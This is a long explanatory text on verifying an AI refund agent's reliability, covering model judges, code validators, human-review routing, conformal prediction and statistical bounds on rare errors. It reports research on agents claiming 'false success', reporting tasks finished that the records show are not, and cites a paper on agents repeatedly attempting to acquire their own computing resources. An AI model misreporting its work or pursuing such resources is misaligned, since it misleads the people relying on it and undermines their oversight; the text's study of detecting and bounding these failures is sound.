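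A validator is code that checks a result against rules or records, like the rule engine that enforces the refund contract. It can't catch mistakes that its rules don't cover. Where the relevant facts are in a system's records, a validator is usually a better choice than a model judge. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared both kinds of checker with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks, and code that read the application's exact state agreed with the human verdicts more closely than a model judge did. Some runs looked nearly right on screen but had left the wrong data behind.

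A model judge can assess things that code can't, such as whether an explanation is plausible, but early judges were poor. In the 2023 blocks study that Samani and Atkeson describe, GPT-4 also judged plans, and it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected only one of 55 valid ones.

Results for LLM judges from 2026 vary widely. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested a GPT-5.6 judge on 80 computer tasks that people had also graded. The judge accepted none of the 60 failures but rejected five of the 20 successes. With only 60 failures in the sample, the actual rate at which it accepts failures could still be as high as 5%.

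*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found much worse performance on work that resembles the shop's. It studies "false success", in which an agent reports that it has finished a task but the records show that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent says it has processed a $686 refund that doesn't exist. False success made up almost half of all failures in airline and retail tasks.

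Advani had five models judge such runs, with five different prompts. The best result was 0.65 on the same scale as the discrimination score above, where guessing gives 0.5. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages, but neither removing those messages nor giving the judge the full task specification raised the score above 0.65. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

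A simple classifier that counts words and phrases scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. Its labels came partly from the wording of the closing messages, which might have inflated the score, but a similar classifier scored 0.95 on a second benchmark where both the labels and the inputs came from software records. For this kind of error, the shop can use code to compare the agent's message with the payment record, so it needs neither a judge nor a classifier.

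For misjudged refunds, the evidence a judge reads probably matters as much as the model it uses. In 44 of Wang and colleagues' failed runs, a verifier approved something wrong. The original error was a bad decision in 16 of these runs, an invented fact in another 16, and a garbled handover between agents in six. A judge that only rereads the agent's reasoning could miss all three kinds of error. According to the annotation, an independent judge that read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the 95 runs, although nobody reran them to check.

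The judge also shouldn't be prone to the same mistakes as the agent. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. They recommend checking each pair of model and judge against known answers. The shop can do this with the planted errors it already uses to test its employees.

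### When a check pays for itself

Samani and Atkeson use the blocks study to show how to weigh a check. Having GPT-4 judge all 100 plans would have stopped seven invalid ones, at the cost of 100 checks and one wrongly rejected plan. For the shop, the weekly gain from a check is

N × [e(1 − a)(L − R) − (1 − e)rR − c]

N is the number of requests, e the agent's error rate, a the false-acceptance rate and r the false-rejection rate. L is the cost of a wrong refund, R the cost of having an employee review a rejected request, and c the cost of one check. The shop has N = 10,000, e = 0.4%, L = $40 and R = $1. Suppose a call to a model judge costs 5 cents and running a few lines of code costs practically nothing. The last two checkers in the table are invented.

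| Checker | Wrong refunds stopped | Right refunds rejected | Weekly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with GPT-4's rates from 2023 | 6 | 181 | −$438 |
| Judge with the GPT-5.6 rates | 40 | 2,490 | −$1,430 |
| Judge that stops half of errors and rejects 2% of right refunds | 20 | 199 | +$81 |
| Code that stops a tenth of errors and rejects 0.1% of right refunds | 4 | 10 | +$146 |

The judge that stops the most errors loses the most money, because it rejects a quarter of all correct refunds. When errors are this rare, false rejections can easily cost more than the errors. The figures also assume that the employee decides every rejected case correctly. If the employee recognises only 80% of the wrong refunds the judge sends, the third checker loses about $79 a week.

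A company may still accept a loss to meet its error target. At the GPT-5.6 rates, at most about two wrong refunds a week would remain, for a net cost of $1,430. Having employees check every request would cost $10,000 and, at a catch rate of 80%, would leave eight wrong refunds. A check that prevents severe errors can be worth far more, since each severe error costs the shop about $20,000.

The same calculation applies to voting. The shop can ask two models from different families and call a third only when they disagree, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. If the correlation is 0.6, the first two would disagree on about 70 requests a week. The extra calls would cost about $500 and prevent about 27 wrong refunds, worth roughly $1,100.

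About 13 wrong refunds a week would remain, and each would have misled at least two models. Another model judge would probably catch a smaller share of these than of planted errors in tests. New information, such as the courier's delivery record or a comparison with the customer's earlier claims, should help more. Some of it arrives during the one-day hold, which caught 60% of past wrong refunds. The remaining cases are likely to be harder, but the shop would meet its target if the hold caught only about a quarter of them.

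## Comparing autonomy levels and choosing which cases a person reviews

If voting and automatic checks don't lower the error rate enough, a company can have people review some of the cases. Suppose the shop skips the vote, so the agent still misjudges 40 of 10,000 requests a week, when the target is ten. If employees catch 80% of the mistakes they review, having them check every request would meet the target but cost $10,000 a week. Checking one finished request in 50 would cost $200 but stop less than one error a week. The shop needs a rule that sends employees few requests but most of the mistakes.

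### What people add and what they spoil

An agent's success rate when it works alone doesn't predict how well it will do with a person involved, because people introduce errors as well as fix them. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, each at one of four levels of involvement. The person edited the agent's plan beforehand, approved or changed its actions, did both, or let it work alone. The table gives the success rates for three of the tasks and the average for all six.

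| Task | Agent alone | Person approves actions | Person edits the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set and change an alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages are close, but the effects on individual tasks are large. The agent's plan put both currency trades into one step, so it skipped one of them unless someone split the step. For the trip, it often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, which people approving its actions could correct. The plan for the alarm was already perfect, and people who edited it made it worse. Being involved in both stages also raised people's mental load. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so the success rates are out of date, but a company can copy the design.

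The procedure that Feng and colleagues propose also runs the same tasks at several autonomy levels, increasing human help each round until the agent passes a threshold. To save money, they suggest starting at the level where the developer expects the agent to pass, and they allow another AI agent to play the helper. This wouldn't give the shop enough information, because the procedure stops once the agent passes and so doesn't show what the other levels would cost. A simulated helper also won't lose concentration after 300 refunds, as a person might.

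### Saved runs and new runs

An employee who reads a finished case can't change the steps the agent took, so the shop can run the agent once on each test request, save the results, and calculate from them what any rule for reviewing finished work would have achieved. Approval during a run can change what the agent does next. If an employee rejects a refund and writes that the delivery date looks wrong, the agent may correct itself, give up, or refund a different order. A saved run can't show which would happen, so the shop needs new runs to test each rule that requires approval during a run. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into READY, a method for testing agents together with their reviewers that Scale AI published in September.

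The shop can avoid much of the extra work if an employee who rejects a refund takes over the case instead of returning it to the agent. With a staged commit, nothing takes effect until the employee decides, so the employee is in effect reviewing finished work, and saved runs are enough to compare autonomy levels.

Saved runs don't capture how the reviewers behave, though. Employees who see only doubtful requests meet errors more often, which should help them stay alert, but the doubtful requests may also be harder to judge. So the shop can use saved runs to narrow down the possible rules, but should try the best one or two with real employees. A full comparison could look like this:

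1. Draw 400 closed requests with agreed answers, and add planted severe errors.
2. Run the agent alone on every request. Use these runs to test no review, audits of a sample, and reviews of finished work.
3. Run the same requests again for each rule that lets an employee step in partway. Repeat every request a few times at each level, so that chance variation between runs doesn't look like an effect of the review.
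4. Show each employee a given request at one level only, so that nobody remembers the answer.
5. For each level, record the errors in every severity class, the right decisions that employees overturned, the minutes they spent, the cost of model calls and the customer's wait.
6. Compare the levels request by request. If approval corrects six requests and spoils four, the average improves by only two, and the four spoiled requests may reveal a fault in the approval screen.

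### How READY chooses a threshold

READY's published experiment tests accept-or-escalate rules. The agent finishes a case and states its confidence. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the harness accepts the result, and otherwise it sends the case to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h

Here c is the share of cases the harness accepts without review, a is the success rate on those cases, and a_h is the success rate on the cases that go to a person. If the harness accepts 70% of cases, 84% of those are right, and reviewers get 90% of the rest right, R is about 86%.

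A higher threshold sends more cases to people and should make the accepted ones more reliable. Each review costs money, so the cheapest rule is the one that accepts the most cases while R still meets the target. Chatrath and colleagues find and test it as follows:

1. They run the agent once on every case and save its answer, its stated confidence, and whether the answer was right.
2. On a randomly chosen half of the cases, they calculate R for each possible threshold. They pick the one that needs the least review while keeping R at least five percentage points above the target.
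3. They freeze that threshold and apply it to the other half.
4. The rule qualifies only if the 95% lower confidence bound on R in the second half meets the target. If it fails, nobody may adjust the threshold and test it again on the same cases.

The separate half is necessary because the threshold that looks best on a few hundred cases partly fits chance patterns in those cases. The five-point margin guards against the same problem. In the experiment, 95% of the rules qualified on the second half with the margin, compared with 46% without it.

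### The clinical-audit experiment

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems, each a model with its harness, on 750 questions about patients' records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent can answer yes, no, or one of two versions of "indeterminate". The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the escalated cases right, but no clinicians reviewed them.

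GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, answering 72.8% and 72.5% of the questions correctly. To qualify at a target of 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

A risk-coverage curve shows this separation. It starts with the cases the agent is most confident about, adds the others in order of falling confidence, and plots the error rate among the cases included so far. On the most confident half of the cases, Claude Sonnet 5 was wrong 16% of the time and GPT-5.4 21%, compared with 27–28% for both on all cases. If the harness had chosen cases for review at random, both systems would have needed a person to review about 48% of cases to reach 81%, the target plus the margin. Ordering the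 cases by confidence reduced that share by roughly 19 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 but only nine for GPT-5.4.

The amount of review rises steeply with the target:

| System | Correct alone | Review at a 71% target | At 76% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 1.9% | 21.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
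| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 12.5% (did not qualify) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |

At a target of 85%, every system needed a person to review more than 90% of its cases. This is partly because the method adds a five-point margin, so an 85% target requires 90% on the first half of the cases, the same success rate assumed for the reviewers.

A comparison at a single target can also mislead, because many systems use only a few confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and it met the 76% target only when every case was reviewed, because no other threshold was strict enough. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence separated right from wrong answers better. Yet Qwen needed review of 62% of cases and MiniMax 34%, because Qwen's nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points. A low review rate doesn't prove that a rule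 is good either. With only 10.9% of cases reviewed, GLM-5.2 had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower bound of that estimate was 72.5%.

Some results depend heavily on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be. If reviewers were always right, Claude Sonnet 5 would need review on 26% of cases to meet the 76% target and GPT-5.4 on 27%, nearly closing the gap between them. If reviewers were right 80% of the time, the figures would be 42% and 69%. Counting a correct answer as a success only if the agent had also followed the required procedure raised the average review rate across all targets from 53% to 70%.

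Chatrath and colleagues also tried sending every "indeterminate" answer to a person, whatever the agent's confidence. Contrary to their expectations, this required slightly less review on average than using confidence alone, 49% against 53%, because indeterminate answers were wrong more often. A company can therefore also use what it knows about its cases to decide which ones a person reviews. The shop could, for example, send every gift return to an employee and use a confidence threshold for everything else.

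No result in this experiment comes near three nines (99.9%). The experiment is useful for its method and for showing how quickly the amount of review grows when confidence is a poor predictor of correctness. It covers only reviews of finished work. Chatrath and colleagues describe how to test approvals during a run but leave large-scale experiments to future work.

### The ceiling set by reviewers

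R is a weighted average of a and a_h, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. In the clinical experiment, the accepted cases were less reliable at every threshold than the 90% assumed for reviewers, so no rule could exceed 90%, and only reviewing every case would reach it.

Whether a similar ceiling applies to the refund agent depends on what its reviewers do. When an employee redoes a request without seeing the agent's decision, a_h is the employee's own accuracy. If employees get one refund in 200 wrong, a_h is 99.5%, lower than the agent's 99.6%. Having employees redo all 10,000 requests would then raise the number of wrong refunds from 40 to 50 a week.

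An employee who only checks the request starts from the agent's decision and looks for mistakes. A wrong refund then gets through only if the agent makes a mistake and the employee misses it:

a_h = 1 − e_r × (1 − k)

e_r is the agent's error rate on the reviewed requests, and k is the employee's catch rate. The formula assumes that someone corrects every false alarm before the customer gets an answer. If employees check all requests with an 80% catch rate, a_h is 99.92%. This ceiling is higher than the accuracy of either the agent or the employee alone, but it depends on the measured catch rate. If employees caught only 39% of errors, as programmers did with silent defects, 24 wrong refunds would remain.

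The same distinction changes the clinical result, because the assumed 90% fits a clinician who redoes each case. A clinician who caught 80% of Claude Sonnet 5's errors and never overturned a correct answer would raise the ceiling to 94.5%.

With both types of reviewer, the result depends on how well the routing signal distinguishes wrong decisions from right ones. If employees catch 80% of the wrong refunds they review, they must review about 94% of all wrong refunds to cut errors from 40 to ten. The table estimates how many requests they must check to reach that share, assuming that the confidence scores of right and wrong decisions follow two bell curves of equal width. Discrimination, as before, is the chance that a right decision has a higher score than a wrong one.

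| Discrimination | Requests to check for ten wrong refunds a week | Fewest wrong refunds possible if employees redo cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 94% | 40 |
| 0.68 (Claude Sonnet 5 in the clinical test) | 81% | 33 |
| 0.90 | 39% | 16 |
| 0.99 | 4% | 5 |

With a signal as weak as those in the clinical test, the shop would still check four requests in five. Employees who redo cases couldn't reach the target even with a signal whose discrimination was 0.90, because beyond a certain point they add more errors than they remove. Redoing works better if the shop compares the employee's decision with the agent's and sends disagreements to a second employee. The final decision is then wrong only when the agent and the first employee make the same mistake, or when the second employee settles a disagreement wrongly.

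The cost comparison that the shop applied to its automatic checks also works for a single request. If an error costs $40 and a $1 check catches 80% of errors, the check is worth its cost when the request has more than about a 3% chance of being wrong. For a $20,000 error and the same check, the break-even chance is one in 16,000. This rule requires calibrated confidence, whereas a threshold chosen from test cases only requires the agent to rank its requests in roughly the right order.

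### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a threshold that guarantees a chosen error rate on average, even when the model's confidence is badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Its system, KnowNo, decides when a robot should ask a person what to do. For example, a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave might find both a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

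1. A language model lists up to four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability.
2. Beforehand, people have labelled the right action in 400 example situations. Each example gets a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means that the model did badly.
3. For a success rate of 85%, the threshold q is the 341st smallest of the 400 scores (0.85 × 401, rounded up).
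4. In a new situation, the system keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

If q is 0.7, the system keeps every action with a probability of at least 30%. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 55% and the metal bowl has 35%, both options remain, so the robot asks which one to use.

The guarantee comes from ranking. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. It therefore has at least an 85% chance of being no higher than the 341st score, in which case the right action is among those the system keeps. The guarantee still holds with a poor model, but the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen experiment with an 85% target, KnowNo needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5,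 and it chose the right plan about equally often with both.

KnowNo can ask for help often even with the better model. When a robot arm sorted food on a table, it succeeded in 74% of trials, just under its 75% target and up from 38% without help, but it asked at least one question in 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person always answers correctly, so the guarantee does not hold as stated if reviewers make mistakes, as the shop's do.

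### Newer versions for agents

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, adapt the method to agents that operate a phone. A separately trained model scores the risk of each tap or keystroke before it happens. Low-risk actions go ahead, and for the others a second model decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider, or stop. The threshold is the highest one that satisfies

(harmful calibration actions below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

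Here n is the number of calibration actions and α is the allowed rate of harm. If the shop applied the formula to whole requests with a limit of one wrong refund in 1,000, it would need at least 999 calibration requests. With 1,999, at most one wrong refund could fall below the threshold. With KnowNo's 400, no threshold would satisfy the formula, even with no errors.

The guarantee's formula counts harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions. The researchers write that a limit of 1% means at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, but if the agent carries out only a fifth of its proposals, up to 5% of the actions it takes could be harmful. The shop's target fits the formula because it limits wrong refunds per 1,000 requests received, not per 1,000 handled without review.

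A single limit for a whole action can also hide errors in its most dangerous part. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate limit for each high-risk part of a tool call, such as the account and the amount when an agent pays an invoice. An agent that makes many harmless errors in one field and chooses the wrong account a few times could meet an overall limit but exceed the limit for accounts. The refund tool has no account field, but the shop could calibrate separate thresholds for gift returns and messages with free text.

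Before choosing a method, a company can calculate whether its target is realistic. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any method must withhold to bring the error rate of the rest down to the target:

(current error rate − target) / (1 − target)

For the refund agent this is (0.004 − 0.001) / 0.999, or 0.3%, so with a perfect signal the agent would need to send only about 30 requests a week to employees. The shares in the earlier table are much larger because the signal is imperfect. On one set of factual questions, where models were wrong 80% of the time, even a system with a perfect signal would have to withhold 78% of answers to reach a 10% error rate.

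Kotte tested six open models on tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions. At error limits of up to 20%, the most successful method could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, data, confidence score and limit, mostly because the models' error rates already exceeded the limit. A typical company's lower confidence scores and smaller data sets would probably not make certification easier.

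### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases, as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. The shop's requests break this assumption when gift returns increase after Christmas, when the shop switches to a new model, or when fraudsters learn what kind of story gets a quick refund. The guarantee then fails without warning, because the threshold stays the same and the harness keeps accepting requests.

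Kotte moved thresholds from one data set to another in 16 tests where the error rate on the new data was above the limit. A fixed threshold broke the limit in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold after each result did no better, although this finding is hard to interpret because the formula as printed loosens the threshold after an error. A monitor given the correct answer to every case never wrongly certified the new data. Few companies could run such a monitor, since finding the correct answer to every request is the work that the agent is meant to save.

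When only the mix of cases has changed, a company can reweight its old calibration data. CORA gives each calibration case a weight equal to its type's share of current cases divided by its share of the calibration set. If gift returns made up 2% of the calibration set and now make up 20% of requests, each old gift return counts as ten cases and every other old request as about 0.8. Reweighting can't correct for a type of request that the calibration set doesn't contain, or for a new model that makes different mistakes on the same requests.

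*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) addresses the harder case of a model that keeps changing while in use. In 20 repeated trials on medical questions, the running error rate never crossed any of three limits: 20%, 25% and 30%. But with limits that high and an error rate of about 28% without any filter, the result provides little evidence about limits near one in 1,000.

Multi-step work creates a similar problem because each action affects the situations that follow. KnowNo handles this by calibrating on complete sequences and scoring each one by the lowest probability the model gave to the right action at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. The shop can do the same by treating each request, rather than each of its ten actions, as one calibration case.

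### Confident errors

A confidence threshold can't separate errors from correct decisions when the agent reports the same confidence in both. Kotte's models reported average confidence of 74–97% on tasks where their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. In the clinical experiment, the Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases.

Suppose the refund agent assigns at least 99% confidence to 15 of its 40 weekly errors, for example because the customer sent a convincing fake photograph. If employees check every request below 99% and catch 80% of the errors among them, they miss five of the other 25. Together with the 15 that nobody checks, the shop still makes 20 wrong refunds a week, twice its target. Conformal prediction doesn't solve this, because at a strict enough error limit it would send nearly every request to a person.

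The remedy is a signal that doesn't depend on the agent's assessment of its own work, such as the courier's record, a second model's disagreement, or a fixed rule for request types the agent often gets wrong.

The shop also has to look for confident errors. If employees see only doubtful requests, the shop never learns how many of the accepted ones were wrong, or whether that number is rising. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend checking a random sample even when the error rate seems low, and weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. If employees check every doubtful request and one in 50 of the others, each error they find among the others represents about 50 such errors. If there are 15 confident errors a week and employees catch 80% of those they check, the sample would reveal only about one error a month.

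## Working out how much evidence a low error rate needs

The shop now has a refund contract, automatic checks, a holding period and a rule for choosing which requests employees see. Before it relies on them, it needs evidence that at most one request in 1,000 ends in a wrong refund and at most one in 100,000 ends in a severe error. The shop has to test the agent and these safeguards together and count the errors that reach customers, because the agent alone still misjudges 40 requests in 10,000.

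### The rule of three

Suppose n independent requests each go wrong with probability p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. For 99% confidence it would be 4.6. At 95% confidence, 3,000 requests without a wrong refund, about two days of traffic, support an error rate of at most one in 1,000. To support a rate of at most one severe error in 100,000, the shop needs 300,000 requests without one, or 30 weeks of traffic.

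Published safety tests are usually far smaller. Kaur (*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, 2026) calculated that a model with no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test, could still have a harm rate of 0.57%. Kaur also audited eight test suites and judged them adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

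If errors occur, the bound is the highest error rate that would give at least a 5% chance of seeing that many errors or fewer. A single severe error raises the number of requests needed from 300,000 to about 474,000.

| Errors found | Requests needed to support 1 in 1,000 | Requests needed to support 1 in 100,000 | Weeks of traffic for 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 30 |
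| 1 | 4,740 | 474,000 | 47 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 | 63 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 1,050,000 | 105 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 1,700,000 | 170 |

A good agent is most likely to fail the smallest test. An agent that averages one wrong refund per 2,000 requests would be comfortably within the shop's target, but it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without an error. The same agent would pass a test of 17,000 requests that allows ten errors about 76% of the time. The shop can run this larger test for wrong refunds, since it takes less than two weeks of traffic, but not for severe errors.

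### The classic argument against testing alone

Two papers from 1993 showed that testing can't establish the reliability that aircraft software needs. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear if one copy were tested, and 114 years if 10,000 were. Extrapolating from how reliability improves as engineers fix bugs doesn't avoid the problem. For one program, their model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

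Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the same point in terms of belief. Someone who has seen a program run without failure for a certain time, and knows nothing else about it, should expect only an even chance that it will run that long again. After 30 weeks without a severe error, the shop would have a 50% chance of another 30. They also found diminishing returns from fixing faults, because the frequent ones show up early and the rare ones remain. In one control system, after the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times.

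The refund agent is much easier to test than a flight computer. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to their one-in-a-billion target would take 1.3 years. The shop can run many copies of its agent at once on old requests. If each run takes two minutes and costs 50 cents, 100 copies could finish 300,000 runs in about four days for $150,000.

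The harder part is finding 300,000 realistic requests and deciding whether the agent handled each one correctly. Having employees check them would cost another $300,000 at $1 a request. For severe errors, code can do most of the checking by comparing the account that received the money with the one that paid and by searching messages for other customers' details. Demonstrating five nines is therefore expensive but possible. To support a claim of one error in 10 million requests, the shop would need 30 million clean requests, or 58 years of traffic, and the classic argument would apply in full.

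Three well-known ways to reduce the amount of testing are to use evidence from before the test, to prove some parts correct, and to break a rare failure into more common stages.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible error rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. When errors are very rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), a study of self-driving cars, requires only a partial statement of the prior, such as 90% confidence that the error rate is at most one in a million. It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit the statement.

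If the test finds no errors, this worst case is simple. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the target. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable agent has its best chance of passing. After n clean requests, the confidence that the agent meets the target is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The table applies this to severe errors, with ε at one in a million and p at one in 100,000.

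| Prior confidence in one in a million | Clean requests for 95% confidence in one in 100,000 | Weeks of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 | 33 |
| 80% | 173,000 | 17 |
| 90% | 83,000 | 8 |

The first row exceeds the 300,000 given by the rule of three because "95% confidence" has two meanings. Under the rule of three, it means an agent with an error rate above the target would have passed at most 5% of the time. In the table, it means a 95% probability that the agent meets the target, given everything the shop knows.

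A 90% prior would save 22 weeks of testing, but the shop needs evidence to justify it. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, built and checked in the same way, later proved free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini show that after n successes in n projects, and with no other knowledge, the expected chance of success in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The shop would therefore need eight comparable projects without a severe error to reach 90%. This assumes that the ninth project resembles the others, which is hard to argue for a new language model. The argument is much stronger for the ordinary code that limits the model, such as a refund tool with no account field.

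Prior confidence can also disappear quickly. Suppose the shop starts with 90% confidence and one of the 83,000 requests ends in a severe error. If the shop assumes that no agent of this kind could have a severe error rate below one in 10 million, its guaranteed confidence drops from 95% to about 17%. The error changes which prior is worst, because a single error would be very surprising if the true rate were one in 10 million.

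The method also assumes that errors are independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the result significantly. It adds that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be for another. The shop would therefore need a new calculation to predict, for example, the chance of a year without a severe error.

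### Proving some of the parts

The shop doesn't need a sample to estimate the rate of an error that code makes impossible, such as one ruled out by the invariants in the refund contract. Littlewood and Strigini object to relying on proofs because a proof can contain mistakes and because it applies to a formal description of a program, not to the program in the real world. Automatic proof checkers have reduced the first problem, but the second remains, since a correct proof about the refund tool doesn't help if someone connects the agent directly to the payment system.

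Suppose the shop can prove that severe errors are possible only in free-text replies, which go to about one customer in 12. It then needs 25,000 clean free-text replies instead of 300,000 clean requests. Collecting these from live traffic would still take 30 weeks, but the shop would have a twelfth as many cases to grade. It could also have employees read all of the free-text replies, about 830 a week, until it has enough evidence, which would cost about $830 a week.

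### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Some failures happen only when several things go wrong in turn. To leak an address, the agent might have to fetch the wrong customer's record, get past a check in the harness, and then include the address in its reply. Engineers who estimate rare events often measure the chance of each stage separately and multiply the results.

Testing stages separately can take far fewer tests than testing whole requests. If the shop tests each of the three stages 46 times, starting from a prepared situation, and none of the 138 tests goes wrong, the 95% upper bound on the chance of all three going wrong in a single pass is one in 100,000. Reaching the same bound by testing whole requests would take 300,000 tests.

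However, that result relies on the strong assumption that each stage is no more likely to go wrong in live use than in the test, whatever has happened before it. If two customers have the same name, the agent may fetch the wrong record, a check that compares only names may miss the error, and the reply may look normal. The shared name has then caused all three stages to fail, so multiplying their separate rates gives far too low an estimate.

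Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* and point out that the stage tests don't check it. Their October paper examines how repeated attempts increase the risk that an agent completes a dangerous multi-step task, such as acquiring its own computing resources. In one example, testers run each of four steps ten times and the agent never succeeds. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps (185 with a more precise calculation). If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that limit for only ten attempts.

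The same distinction matters for a fraudster who keeps writing to the refund agent. Suppose a fraud has three stages, each with a one-in-50 chance of working, and the fraudster makes ten attempts at individual stages. If every failure ends the conversation and sends the fraudster back to the first stage, the chance of completing the fraud within those ten attempts is about one in 16,000. If the fraudster can continue from the last successful stage, the chance is about one in 1,200.

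Multilevel splitting, an older simulation method, makes starting points more realistic. Engineers save the situations in which earlier runs reached a given stage, then start many new runs from them. The shop could do this with logged cases in which the agent fetched a wrong record, but it would need enough cases to cover the different reasons the agent does so.

### What counts as an independent case

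The rule of three applies to independent cases, and many tests contain fewer of those than they seem to. If the shop runs 600 requests five times each without an error, it has 3,000 clean runs but only 600 different requests, so the bound for new requests is 0.5%, not 0.1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) warns against counting correlated actions as additional independent trials. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that steps within a run are a poor unit because each depends on the context left by the previous ones.

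Requests from the same customer are also related. Suppose a clean test has 3,000 requests, three from each of 1,000 customers, and errors on the same customer's requests have a correlation of 0.5. By the rule of thumb used earlier for correlated votes, the test provides about as much evidence as 1,500 independent requests, and the bound doubles to 0.2%. A clean test has no errors to estimate that correlation from, so the safest choice is to count customers instead of requests, which gives a bound of 0.3%.

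Whether a system passes can depend on what counts as one case. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports an evaluation that found no false detections in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false detection rate. Counting a component again for each condition it was tested under gives 54 clean cases and a bound of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety verdict on the first figure and reports the second only as a descriptive result.

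*ZeroGate* (2026) describes software that decides which agent actions to allow. The software allowed none of the 1,360 test requests that it should have stopped, and the 95% interval for the rate of wrongly allowed requests extends to 0.28%. But the developers wrote the requests themselves, and many are related, so the paper doesn't present this figure as a bound for real attacks.

A company that buys an agent may not learn how many cases the vendor tested. A published error rate of 0% might mean no errors in 20 cases, which is consistent with a true error rate of 14%, or no errors in 3,000. It might also mean four errors in 1,000, rounded down. The buyer should ask for the number of errors, the number of different cases, and how the vendor chose them.

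### Graders that err more often than the agent

Suppose a model judge grades 10,000 test requests, ten of which ended in a wrong refund. If the judge catches 80% of errors and rejects 1% of correct decisions, it reports eight real errors and about 100 false ones, so the error rate looks like 1.08% instead of 0.1%. A perfect agent would also have received about 100 false reports. Chance alone moves this count by about ten in either direction, so the judge's total isn't enough to tell a perfect agent from one that made ten errors.

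Subtracting the expected false reports doesn't help much, because the shop doesn't know their rate precisely enough. If the judge rejects ten of 1,000 decisions known to be right, its true false-rejection rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That range is more than ten times as wide as the error rate the shop is trying to measure.

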